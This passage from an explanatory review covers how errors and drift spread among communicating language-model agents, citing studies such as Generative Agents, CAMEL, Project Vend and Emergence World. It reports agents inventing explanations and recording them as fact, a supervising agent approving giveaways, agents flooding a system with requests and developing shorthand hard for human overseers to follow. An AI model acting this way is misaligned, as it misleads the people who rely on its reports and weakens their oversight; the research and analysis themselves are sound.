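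The partner had a large effect here too. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous reply. A model's position thus depended mainly on the message it had just received, so a drifting model may be able to recover. In one example, Qwen drifted far from the assistant while playing a criminal, then returned after a series of ordinary practical questions, but a closed loop between two drifting models has no one to ask such questions.

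The blogger Scott Alexander proposed an explanation in 2025 that combines training with the partner's influence. As Ko and Geiping summarise it, each model returns its partner's positive tendencies in slightly stronger form. If each message were 5 per cent warmer than the last, the thirtieth reply would be more than four times as warm as the opening message. This would explain why similar models reinforce each other, but not why GPT-5.6 Luna grew more detached or why single models also level off.

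Assistant training is also unnecessary for at least one kind of collapse. The base models that Maiti and colleagues connected had no such training and still fell into loops, although the short limit on their replies may have contributed.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The closed loop probably produces much of the repetition, while training influences what the models repeat and the partner can speed up the process or redirect it. This is a judgement from experiments that each changed only part of the system. To test it, researchers could take a model whose developer has released both the base version and the finished assistant, such as Gemma 2, and run both versions in the same conditions. In one condition, the partner's messages would come from people who wrote them in advance, so nothing the model wrote could affect them. If only one explanation were true, the results should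 look like this:

| Main cause | Assistant alone | Two assistants | Assistant with fixed human messages | Two base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Stay broad |
| Partner | Stays broad | Narrow | Stays broad | Narrow |
| Closed loop | Narrows | Narrow | Stays broad | Narrow |

A mixture of causes would give intermediate results, so the researchers would need to measure how much the conversations narrow as well as whether they do. They would need to count topics as well as measure distance from the start, and read the transcripts to check that they had not counted nonsense as variety. Base models would also need example dialogue to make them take turns.

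Such an experiment would need more runs than Kong and colleagues used. With three runs per condition, the standard error of their comparisons was often around 0.04. Detecting a change of 0.05 four times out of five would take about 15 runs per condition.

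## When errors grow and when they shrink

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are never corrected, but corrections were common in the debates of Du and colleagues and in the cascades of Jamshidi and colleagues. These results are compatible if the outcome depends on how often an exchange makes correct claims wrong and how often it corrects wrong ones.

### Two rates

Suppose that at each step a correct claim becomes wrong with probability a, and a wrong claim becomes correct with probability b. If w(t) is the share of claims that are wrong after t steps, then

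w(t) = w(t−1) × (1 − b) + (1 − w(t−1)) × a

The share stops changing when as many claims go wrong as get fixed, so that a × (1 − w) = b × w. This happens at

w* = a / (a + b)

Each step multiplies the wrong share's distance from w* by 1 − a − b, so when the rates a and b are small, the wrong share moves steadily towards w* from above or below.

Suppose a text contains 100 correct claims, and each step makes 2 per cent of the correct claims wrong (a = 2 per cent). If nothing repairs errors (b = 0), about 64 claims are wrong after 50 steps, and eventually all of them will be. This is LeCun's case, applied to each claim separately. If each step instead repairs 10 per cent of the wrong claims (b = 10 per cent), about 12 claims are wrong after ten steps, and the number levels off near 17. Even poor repair, which in this example leaves 90 per cent of the wrong claims uncorrected at each step, makes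 a large difference.

Whether errors grow also depends on how many the text starts with. At the same rates, a text with 42 wrong claims would have about 24 after ten steps, an amplification factor of 0.56, while a text with five would have about 13, a factor of 2.7. This probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. Mohamed and colleagues started their translation chains from the original texts, which could only get worse. Du and colleagues used questions that a single model got wrong roughly a quarter to a third of the time, so there were many errors for debate to correct.

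Repair also matters more in longer chains. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses a similar model, in which each agent may first repair its input and then corrupts 10 per cent of good material. With no repair, the expected share of corrupted outputs is 41 per cent after five steps and 93 per cent after 25. If each agent repairs 20 per cent of bad inputs, the figures are 29 and 36 per cent.

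### Same repair rate, opposite results

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates by asking 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers without any new information. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | Llama-3.1-70B, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled (a) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
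| Wrong answers fixed (b) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Wrong before revision | 82.6% | 10.7% |
| Wrong after revision | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| a / (a + b) | 35% | 13% |

Revision helped the smaller model a lot and slightly hurt the larger one, even though the smaller model was more than three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. The larger model started with mostly right answers, so revision had more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set.

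Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the condition for a revision to help, where p is the share of answers that are right beforehand:

b / a > p / (1 − p)

If 75 per cent of the answers are right, a round of review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more than three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95 per cent, it must be more than 19 times as likely. Review can therefore help a weak model but harm a strong one, even if the reviewer's chances of fixing a wrong answer and of spoiling a right one do not change.

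The test of the two-rate model is whether the rates stay the same in later rounds. These figures cover only one revision, where the change in accuracy follows from the rates by arithmetic, so they don't test the model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, asked models the same question again for five rounds, each time showing them only their latest answer. They estimated the two rates from the first revision and used them to predict accuracy in the later rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy across a range of models and question sets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still approached the same level, as the formula implies. However, the models never saw their older answers, which made the rates more likely to stay constant.

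### When the rates change

The two-rate model is only an illustration. It treats all claims as equally easy to spoil or fix, and it leaves out cases where one false claim leads to another or where an agent deletes a claim. It also assumes that a and b are constant, which is often untrue.

In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, models made more mistakes when their context contained more mistakes, so *a* increased with the wrong share. If *a* increased from 2 to 5 per cent in the earlier example while *b* stayed at 10 per cent, the wrong share would level off at 33 per cent instead of 17 per cent.

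Agents can also become less likely to catch errors as work passes between them. In Singh and Pawar's pipelines, the chance that an error went undetected kept rising as the material changed form, and reached 89.3 per cent at the third handover. Multiplying the chances for all three handovers gives an expected survival rate of 10.6 per cent, but 16.2 per cent of errors survived. Perhaps the errors that escaped one agent were also the hardest for the next to catch.

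A stronger model may not have a higher repair rate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides repair into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. It hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to fix. If the rates of new errors and of repair both halved, errors in a long exchange would build up more slowly but eventually reach the same level.

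Reitich tested whether the rates from one step can help predict the outcome of two steps. Mistral solved a problem again after reading Llama 3.2's solution, and then Qwen 2.5 checked the answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. With one set of rates for all problems, the prediction for new problems was off by 12 percentage points on pairs of linear equations and 11 points on the most complex arithmetic. Separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to 2 and 6 points, so rates measured on easy tasks may not hold for hard ones.

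### Who reads whom

Two models can help or harm each other, depending on which one reads the other's work. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and Mistral 500 arithmetic problems. Llama alone got 84 per cent right. After reading Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67 per cent.

With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35 to 85 per cent. It corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones. Llama alone was nearly as accurate as Mistral with Llama's help, so including Mistral added almost nothing to accuracy.

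Extra material can make a model more likely to corrupt an answer that was already good. Reitich asked Llama to revise 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them without extra material and 100 when it also received material from Mistral. This experiment could not show whether the same material would have helped repair faulty programs.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on six kinds of work, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. It used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. The study tested four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a coordinating agent assigned the work and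 checked the results. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth had a coordinator but also allowed some direct messages between agents.

The best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones only 4.4 times. These figures don't mean that the teams made 17 or four times as many mistakes. They are what Kim and colleagues call a trace-level factor, an estimate of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The task-level factor is much closer to the usual meaning of amplification:

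task-level factor = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share a single agent fails)

| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks completed | Task-level factor from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Debate between equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

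Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, but their overall averages give a lower factor for every team except the independent one. The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret because the independent agents did not coordinate and took only 58 per cent more turns than a single agent. The trace-level factor also did not predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

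In Kim and colleagues' study, teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 per cent more. This is consistent with the good results that Choi and colleagues got from independent agents, because their program took the most common answer, whereas Kim and colleagues' program passed everything on, mistakes included.

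Fewer factual errors did not always mean more completed tasks. In financial analysis, central coordination raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations. In a planning game based on Minecraft, central coordination lowered the average score from 0.568 to 0.282. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages about these two tasks.

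Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent that already completed more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This fits Reitich's condition, since a better starting point leaves less to repair, but the overhead of the extra messages could also explain it. The evidence for the threshold weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six kinds of task, so 45 per cent is at best a rough guide.

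### Following an injected error

To find out what individual agents do with a mistake, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran each team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error. Another model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. The researchers then fitted two relationships for each agent:

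change in input = A × changes in the material it receives

change in output = M × change in input

With one kind of error, A and M are ordinary numbers. If A is 1 and M is 0.6, the agent passes on 60 per cent of the change, and two such agents in a row pass on 36 per cent. If M is above 1, the agent enlarges the change. If the error can reach the final agent by several routes, the contributions from each route add up. The full method, REPA, tracks four kinds of error at once, so A and M become tables of numbers.

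For new questions, REPA uses the inserted error and the arrangement of the team to predict the change in the final answer, without using what the agents write in between. Yu and colleagues tested it on six arrangements and three Qwen models. Its ranking of how strongly errors would spread under different conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final answer directly from the inserted error, ignoring the agents in between.

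REPA predicted the size of the change less well. Its average error was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the direct regression. It also predicts how far the answer moves, not the chance that the answer is wrong. A developer could use it to compare two designs, but not to promise a particular error rate.

Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received an error as part of the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when just one agent received it. In the second case, the other agents still had correct material, which would make repair much easier. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

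These measurements can also show where help would be most useful. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence only to the agent that REPA selected. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over teams with no retrieved evidence, and token use rose by 16 per cent.

The method in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) learns one effect for messages from a sender that is right and another for messages from a sender that is wrong. Either effect can raise or lower the receiver's risk, whereas some other methods assume that a less reliable sender can only make the receiver less reliable. The method distinguished right final answers from wrong ones somewhat better than an estimate based on the receiver's text alone. The agents were very small Qwen models. The method works only after they have finished, so it can flag a bad answer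 but can't stop an agent from accepting a bad message.

### A liar and a lone witness

An agent that accepts fewer messages will pick up fewer false claims but also miss more corrections. Anthropic tested both effects.

In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the liar eventually contradicted the honest scouts. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

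The second was the split-facts test described earlier. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, and only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose correctly. For a group to succeed, one agent had to mention a fact that only it knew, and the others had to take that fact seriously even though it went against the apparent consensus.

More suspicion would help in the first test, where accepting a lie turns a good decision into a bad one, but it would hurt in the second, where the group starts out favouring the wrong option and needs to accept a correction. The two situations can look much the same to an agent, since in each one source disagrees with several others. That source is probably lying in the first test but may hold the deciding fact in the second.

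The two-rate model shows why changing the overall level of trust has limited value. Suppose that 20 per cent of the messages an agent receives are wrong, and that it accepts each message with probability t, whether the message is right or wrong. Then a = 0.2t and b = 0.8t, so

w* = 0.2t / (0.2t + 0.8t) = 0.2

The agent ends up wrong 20 per cent of the time whatever the value of t, and more suspicion only makes it reach that rate more slowly. If it were three times as likely to accept a right message as a wrong one, its error rate would fall to about 8 per cent. The long-run error rate therefore depends on how well the agent can tell right messages from wrong ones.

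Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so suspicion alone can't explain its advantage. Part of its success with the split facts may have come from sharing what it knew, though, since a group can't weigh a fact that nobody mentions. Anthropic points out that people make trust conditional through reputation and institutions such as courts and peer review, while agents usually meet with no record of who has been reliable.

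The repair and corruption rates also moved together in experiments that changed the prompt or the order of the answers. When Zhang told models more forcefully to change their answers, they fixed more wrong ones but spoiled even more right ones. Reitich had a model choose among four answers to a maths problem, with the original answer listed first, and then shuffled the list. The model had tended to pick whatever came first, so shuffling made it abandon the original answer more often. The estimated repair rate rose from 26 to 35 per cent, and the corruption rate from 2 to 8 per cent. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.5 to 77 per cent, or five questions out of 200.

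### Larger groups

If agents switch between right and wrong answers at constant rates, the share of wrong answers can settle at only one level. In a group, however, an agent's chance of changing its mind may depend on how many others agree with it, and the share can then settle at more than one level.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents at a time each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings but knows nothing about the rest of the group. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

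With 24 agents, the group's choice often differed from what its members would have chosen alone. The group sometimes amplified a preference that individual agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of its copies favoured "African". Groups could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

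Larger groups were more predictable. As the researchers increased the size of the GPT-4o groups, the share that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 72, then 98 and then 100 per cent. A few early matches can decide the outcome by chance in a small group, but these accidents tend to cancel out in a large one, so a slight but consistent pull towards one word decides the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

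The researchers also calculated what would happen in an infinitely large group. For most combinations of model and words, either only the favoured word was stable, or both words were. When both are stable, a group that starts close enough to agreeing on the less favoured word can stay with it. A false belief might persist in the same way if agents became less willing to correct it as more of them repeated it.

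A larger group doesn't always find it easier to agree. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents chose between two meaningless options after seeing everyone else's current choice. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives the rule that the agents followed:

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here P is the chance of choosing the first option, and m is that option's lead, from −1 if nobody has chosen it to 1 if everyone has. β, called the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When the lead is small, agents who choose again produce, on average, a lead of about β × m. If β is 1.5, a lead of 2 percentage points becomes 3 points among the new choices, and the group tends towards agreement. If β is 0.8, the lead becomes 1.6 points and fades over time.

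For some models, β fell below one as the group grew, and the agents stopped reaching agreement. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to how well a model detects the size of a majority. This limit did not apply to Flint's agents, because each saw only its own recent partners.

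Neither game had a right answer, so the results show how groups agree, not how often they agree on something false. They also show that a small test can predict the wrong outcome for a larger group. Someone who tested Llama agents one at a time would have expected "straight" to win, but a group of six would probably have chosen "gay".

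## Whether the same happens in simulated societies and agent teams

Most of the conversations that narrowed had no task and no environment. Agents in working systems usually have a task, a store of memories and an environment to act on, such as a shop or a shared set of files. Any of these might prevent drift. A task could give the agents a point at which to stop, and memory could preserve facts that the conversation has moved past. An environment could supply new information, so that the agents aren't responding only to each other.

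### A town with a memory

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues ran 25 GPT-3.5 agents in a simulated town called Smallville for two days of game time. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job, character and acquaintances. One of them, Isabella, also started with the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café.

Everything an agent perceived went into a list called the memory stream. The list soon grew too long for the model's context, so a program gave every entry a score and used the entries with the highest scores:

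score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5 per cent per game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is the model's rating from 1 to 10, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation. The program rescales each part to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Because recency is measured from the last retrieval and not from the event, retrieving an entry makes the program more likely to retrieve it again, whether or not it is accurate.

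Agents also drew conclusions from their memories, a step that Park and colleagues call reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events exceeded 150 in total, the model generated three questions that the latest 100 entries might answer. It then retrieved memories for each question and inferred conclusions from them, citing the entries it used. These conclusions joined the memory stream, where later reflections could build on them. Without reflection, a simulated student called Klaus chose a neighbour he only ever met in passing when asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

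The last part of the design was planning. The model outlined each day in five to eight parts, then divided these into hour-long blocks and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch three times, at noon, 12:30 and one.

In a test of the design, 100 people ranked agents' interview answers by how believable they were. The full version scored highest, at 29.9 on a scale that works like chess ratings. The score fell to 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without any access to the memory stream. The judges could look up an agent's memories, but believability is a looser standard than accuracy.

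Park and colleagues checked the agents' accuracy separately and found few errors. When asked at the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, and eight knew that a resident called Sam was running for mayor. The researchers traced each of these answers to a conversation in the agent's memory. Of the agents' 453 answers about whether they knew one another, only six were hallucinations.

This is much better than the translation chains that turned a lorry into a small car. But the news was short, and it probably passed through few agents because Isabella could invite many guests herself. The interviews also covered only whether there was a party and who was running, so they give little evidence of how well the details survived.

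### Embellishments and good manners

The agents rarely invented whole experiences, but they did add unfounded details to real ones. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had discussed. Another agent, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

The agents also failed to retrieve memories they had. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, even though he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. The program had apparently retrieved his memory of planning the discussion without his memory of hearing about the party.

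The agents were oddly formal, too. Mei would greet her husband politely, ask about his day and end with "It was good talking to you as always." Other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to Isabella, who rarely said no. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it, although that interest had not been part of her original character.

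This is persona drift, and memory may have made it worse. Each time Isabella agreed to an idea, the conversation entered her memory stream, where it could later count as evidence of her interests. Park and colleagues suspected that the politeness came from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

### Records that nobody reads

Two game days gave these habits little time to develop. Later projects ran agents for weeks or months and gave them real tools. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes one of the longest, the AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own virtual computer, and they share a group chat, email and documents. Their goals have included opening merchandise shops and reducing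 global poverty.

After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version and continues from that. These summaries tend to keep conclusions but lose the reasoning behind them and any doubts about them. For example, "I verified before reporting" can stay in the file long after the details of what the agent verified are gone.

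Within a session, agents often catch such mistakes by checking their action logs, but after several summaries only the conclusion is left. An agent that finds a gap may invent a plausible explanation and treat it as fact. Kozobarich warns that other agents can then document the invention and base decisions on it. In the two-rate model, summarising lowers the repair rate because it removes the evidence needed for repair. Once several agents have written the claim down, they may also appear to have confirmed it independently.

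More records have not solved the problem. The agents write handover notes, guides for newcomers and lists of lessons learned, but they seldom reread them and later relearn the same lessons. They can now search the Village's history, but that hasn't changed much either.

Researchers studied the same issue in TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents leave written artefacts for others to find. According to Kozobarich's summary, information became more stable when agents read, changed and combined what others had written, while unread artefacts had little effect. Reuse can also preserve habits. The technology company Cognizant (2026) reports that one TerraLingua agent, which began with a name but no personality instructions, started writing poetry. The habit spread through about 28 generations of its descendants, which adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS" and produced nearly 6,000 poems.

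### The accountant and the actor

Early evidence on roles was discouraging, although memory might be expected to help most there, since an agent only has to remember who it is. In the 2023 paper *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues paired two copies of GPT-3.5, one as a user who gave instructions and one as an assistant who carried them out. They generated 25,000 conversations by combining 50 user roles with 50 assistant roles and using ten tasks for each pair of roles.

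Sometimes the assistant started giving the instructions and the user followed them. Other times the assistant repeated the instruction, or promised to do something and never did it. Pairs also sometimes got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye, and some kept going even while remarking that they were stuck.

The prompts therefore included "Never flip roles!" and "Never instruct me!" A program also ended the conversation if the assistant gave an instruction, if the user gave none for three rounds, or if the two reached 40 messages. The user could end it by writing an agreed word once the task was done.

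Despite these problems, people preferred the pairs' solutions to a single answer from GPT-3.5 in 76 per cent of comparisons, and the single answer in 10 per cent. Some of that advantage may come from GPT-4, a stronger model that condensed each pair's conversation into the solution people read.

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, examined when roles flipped in the CAMEL conversations. In one, an accountant was supposed to instruct an actor who was helping with financial statements. By the ninth message, the accountant was promising to enter the expenses itself, and the actor replied by asking for the next request. Flips were rare in the first six messages, and conversations that contained one averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 overall. This gap doesn't prove that the risk rises as a conversation goes on, because longer conversations have more chances for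 a flip and the gap could appear even if every message carried the same risk.

Das and colleagues also looked for topic drift in 200 transcripts in which a model solved puzzles by playing several characters. They classed 66 as containing digressions, so having a puzzle to solve did not keep every conversation on topic. The model answered correctly in 53 per cent of the transcripts with digressions and 72 per cent of the rest, though hard puzzles could have caused both the digressions and the wrong answers.

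### Customers who sound like sellers

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested newer customer and seller agents, whose instructions to maximise their own scores gave them a stronger incentive to stay in role. Many customers still began to write like the seller. The table shows the share of completed conversations in which this happened for four customer models, with ranges across car sales, hotel bookings and industrial supplies.

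| Customer's model | Conversations with a lapse |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

For some models, the rate varied greatly by setting. GPT-4o's was 58 per cent in car sales and 17 per cent in industrial supplies. Model size was a poor guide to the rate, since the small Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 11.5 per cent. Reasoning before each reply lowered the average only slightly, from 37.7 per cent to 32.8 per cent, and more reasoning effort did not lower it further.

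The lapses came at turn 7.6 on average, so a test of three or four turns would have missed most of them. Customers lapsed more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues think this may be because training data contain more examples of models speaking for a business.

In conversations between a doctor and a patient, most models had no lapses, perhaps because the doctor's authority keeps the two roles apart. But Llama-3.1-8B lapsed in 30 per cent of these conversations, more than in sales conversations, so a clear difference in authority doesn't protect every model.

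Stronger prompts helped only some models. One version told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64 and 73 per cent whatever the prompt. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns disrupted the conversation.

The best remedy was to make the agent fill in two fields in every reply, first its role and then its message. The program passed only the message to the other agent. The GPT and Claude Sonnet models then lapsed in about 9 per cent of conversations. This probably works because the role is near the end of the agent's context when it starts the message. Shekkizhar and colleagues could not test the two fields on the Gemini 2.5 models, which had trouble combining them with tools, so it is unknown whether they would help the model that lapsed most often.

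### After the work is done

Agents don't always stop talking when their task is done. *MARG* (2024) describes a team of agents that reviews scientific papers. After finishing a review, the leader would sometimes thank the others, they would reply that it was welcome, and it would thank them for their responses. The messages soon became identical. A program now looks for exact repeats and tells the agent not to send that message again. This check is sensible and takes little compute, but it would miss the OLMo models' long goodbyes because each was worded differently.

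Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's offices, run by an agent called Claudius. In the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same Claude model. The two discussed strategy in their own chat channel. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence", much like the spiritual bliss conversations between copies of Claude.

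The agents still mentioned the shop's sales figures in these messages, but as one more thing to praise. In one exchange, they celebrated going from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline" and congratulated each other on the ultimate final achievement. At night there were presumably few customers or staff to interrupt, so the two agents would have been in a nearly closed loop, despite their job and their tools.

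Anthropic eventually stopped the mystical talk with firmer prompts. It doesn't say how many nights were affected, and it kept changing the models, tools and instructions during the project. The case therefore shows this can happen in a working system, but not how often.

Cash was also a poor check on Claudius. Its job included stopping the shop from giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, both agents were ready to sign. A staff member then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

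Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their use of the same model. Other changes worked better. Claudius made more realistic offers once it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, did well partly because its job was clearly separate.

### Shorthand and slogans

Agents can also develop peculiar language when they have plenty to do. In September 2026 the New York company Emergence reported on the second season of Emergence World, in which 80 agents lived in eight simulated worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth mixed them. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the agents earned money, voted, acquired reputations and used more than 120 tools, and the worlds received real news and New York weather from outside.

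Agents running on a Mistral model began warning each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning that others would judge them by their past behaviour. The phrase appeared more than 5,000 times, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). If ten agents in the Mistral world wrote all of these, each used the phrase about 31 times a day on average.

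Other expressions were harder to follow. A Claude agent described a document that had improved through three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers.

Baronchelli, who studies how groups form conventions, notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent would introduce a term and others would adopt it, until they used it without explanation. Some of the press made this sound more sinister than the reported phrases support. Euronews ran the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), and Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026) suggests a motive.

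Useful shorthand should have a meaning that a newcomer can learn, and different agents should apply it to the same things. "Cold read" seems to qualify. It meant a check by someone with no stake in the outcome, and agents in the mixed world used it 1,472 times. It is shorter than the definition and just as clear to a reader who knows it.

A slogan becomes less informative as it spreads. If a phrase appears in a share p of messages, then seeing it conveys

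information = −log₂(p) bits

A phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 messages conveys about 10 bits, and one that appears in half of them conveys 1 bit. A phrase that appears in 99 per cent of messages conveys about 0.014 bits, so a reader learns almost nothing from it. "The ledger remembers", which SmarterArticles compares to a stamp, may have become similarly uninformative through repetition. It could still have worked as a reminder to behave well, but checking that would require the transcripts, which Emergence had not released by late September.

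Repetitive messages were not always hard to understand. The Mistral agents repeated a favourite slogan but remained mostly readable. SmarterArticles reports that in the first days, human reviewers could not follow about 55 per cent of messages from Gemini agents, 50 per cent from OpenAI's, over 40 per cent from Claude and 20 per cent from DeepSeek.

The 55 per cent is hard to interpret, because someone reading the internal chat of an unfamiliar hospital ward would also miss a good deal. The amount that reviewers still couldn't follow after being given a glossary would be a better estimate of lost meaning.

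Shorthand that works for agents can still be bad for people. Baronchelli points to agents in OpenAI's evaluations that found a shared message board and developed their own shorthand and rules for coordinating there. The research groups METR and Redwood documented these conventions while investigating an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Thirty agents, one name

Agents built on the same model can behave alike before they communicate. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment. Each could create a branch (a separate copy of the shared code) and give it any name. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop".

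In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". On another team, which was free to make anything impressive, more than half the members started either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. Members with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to each other about their work.

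The agents chose the identical branch names at the start, so conversation can't have caused them. The names look like the defaults of a shared model, and they show why copies of a model make poor independent checks. Agents can also cause trouble by all making the same reasonable choice. In one test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects less uniformity in ordinary use, where agents will have different histories and often different models.

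The full game-building experiment gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Anthropic measured what share of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the common version, and how much the agents worked on the same files. For the second measure, it scored each agent by averaging the share of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which means that it mostly kept to its own work.

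Results varied by model generation. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well at both sharing files and getting changes accepted.

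Instructions mattered much less. Anthropic tried a general request to form teams, a list of specific roles, and a hierarchy under a chief executive, but the games were bad in every case. Their controls were confusing, and they ran too fast for a person to keep up. Coordination had improved from one generation to the next, but the agents still lacked a sense of what would be fun to play.

### What a goal changes

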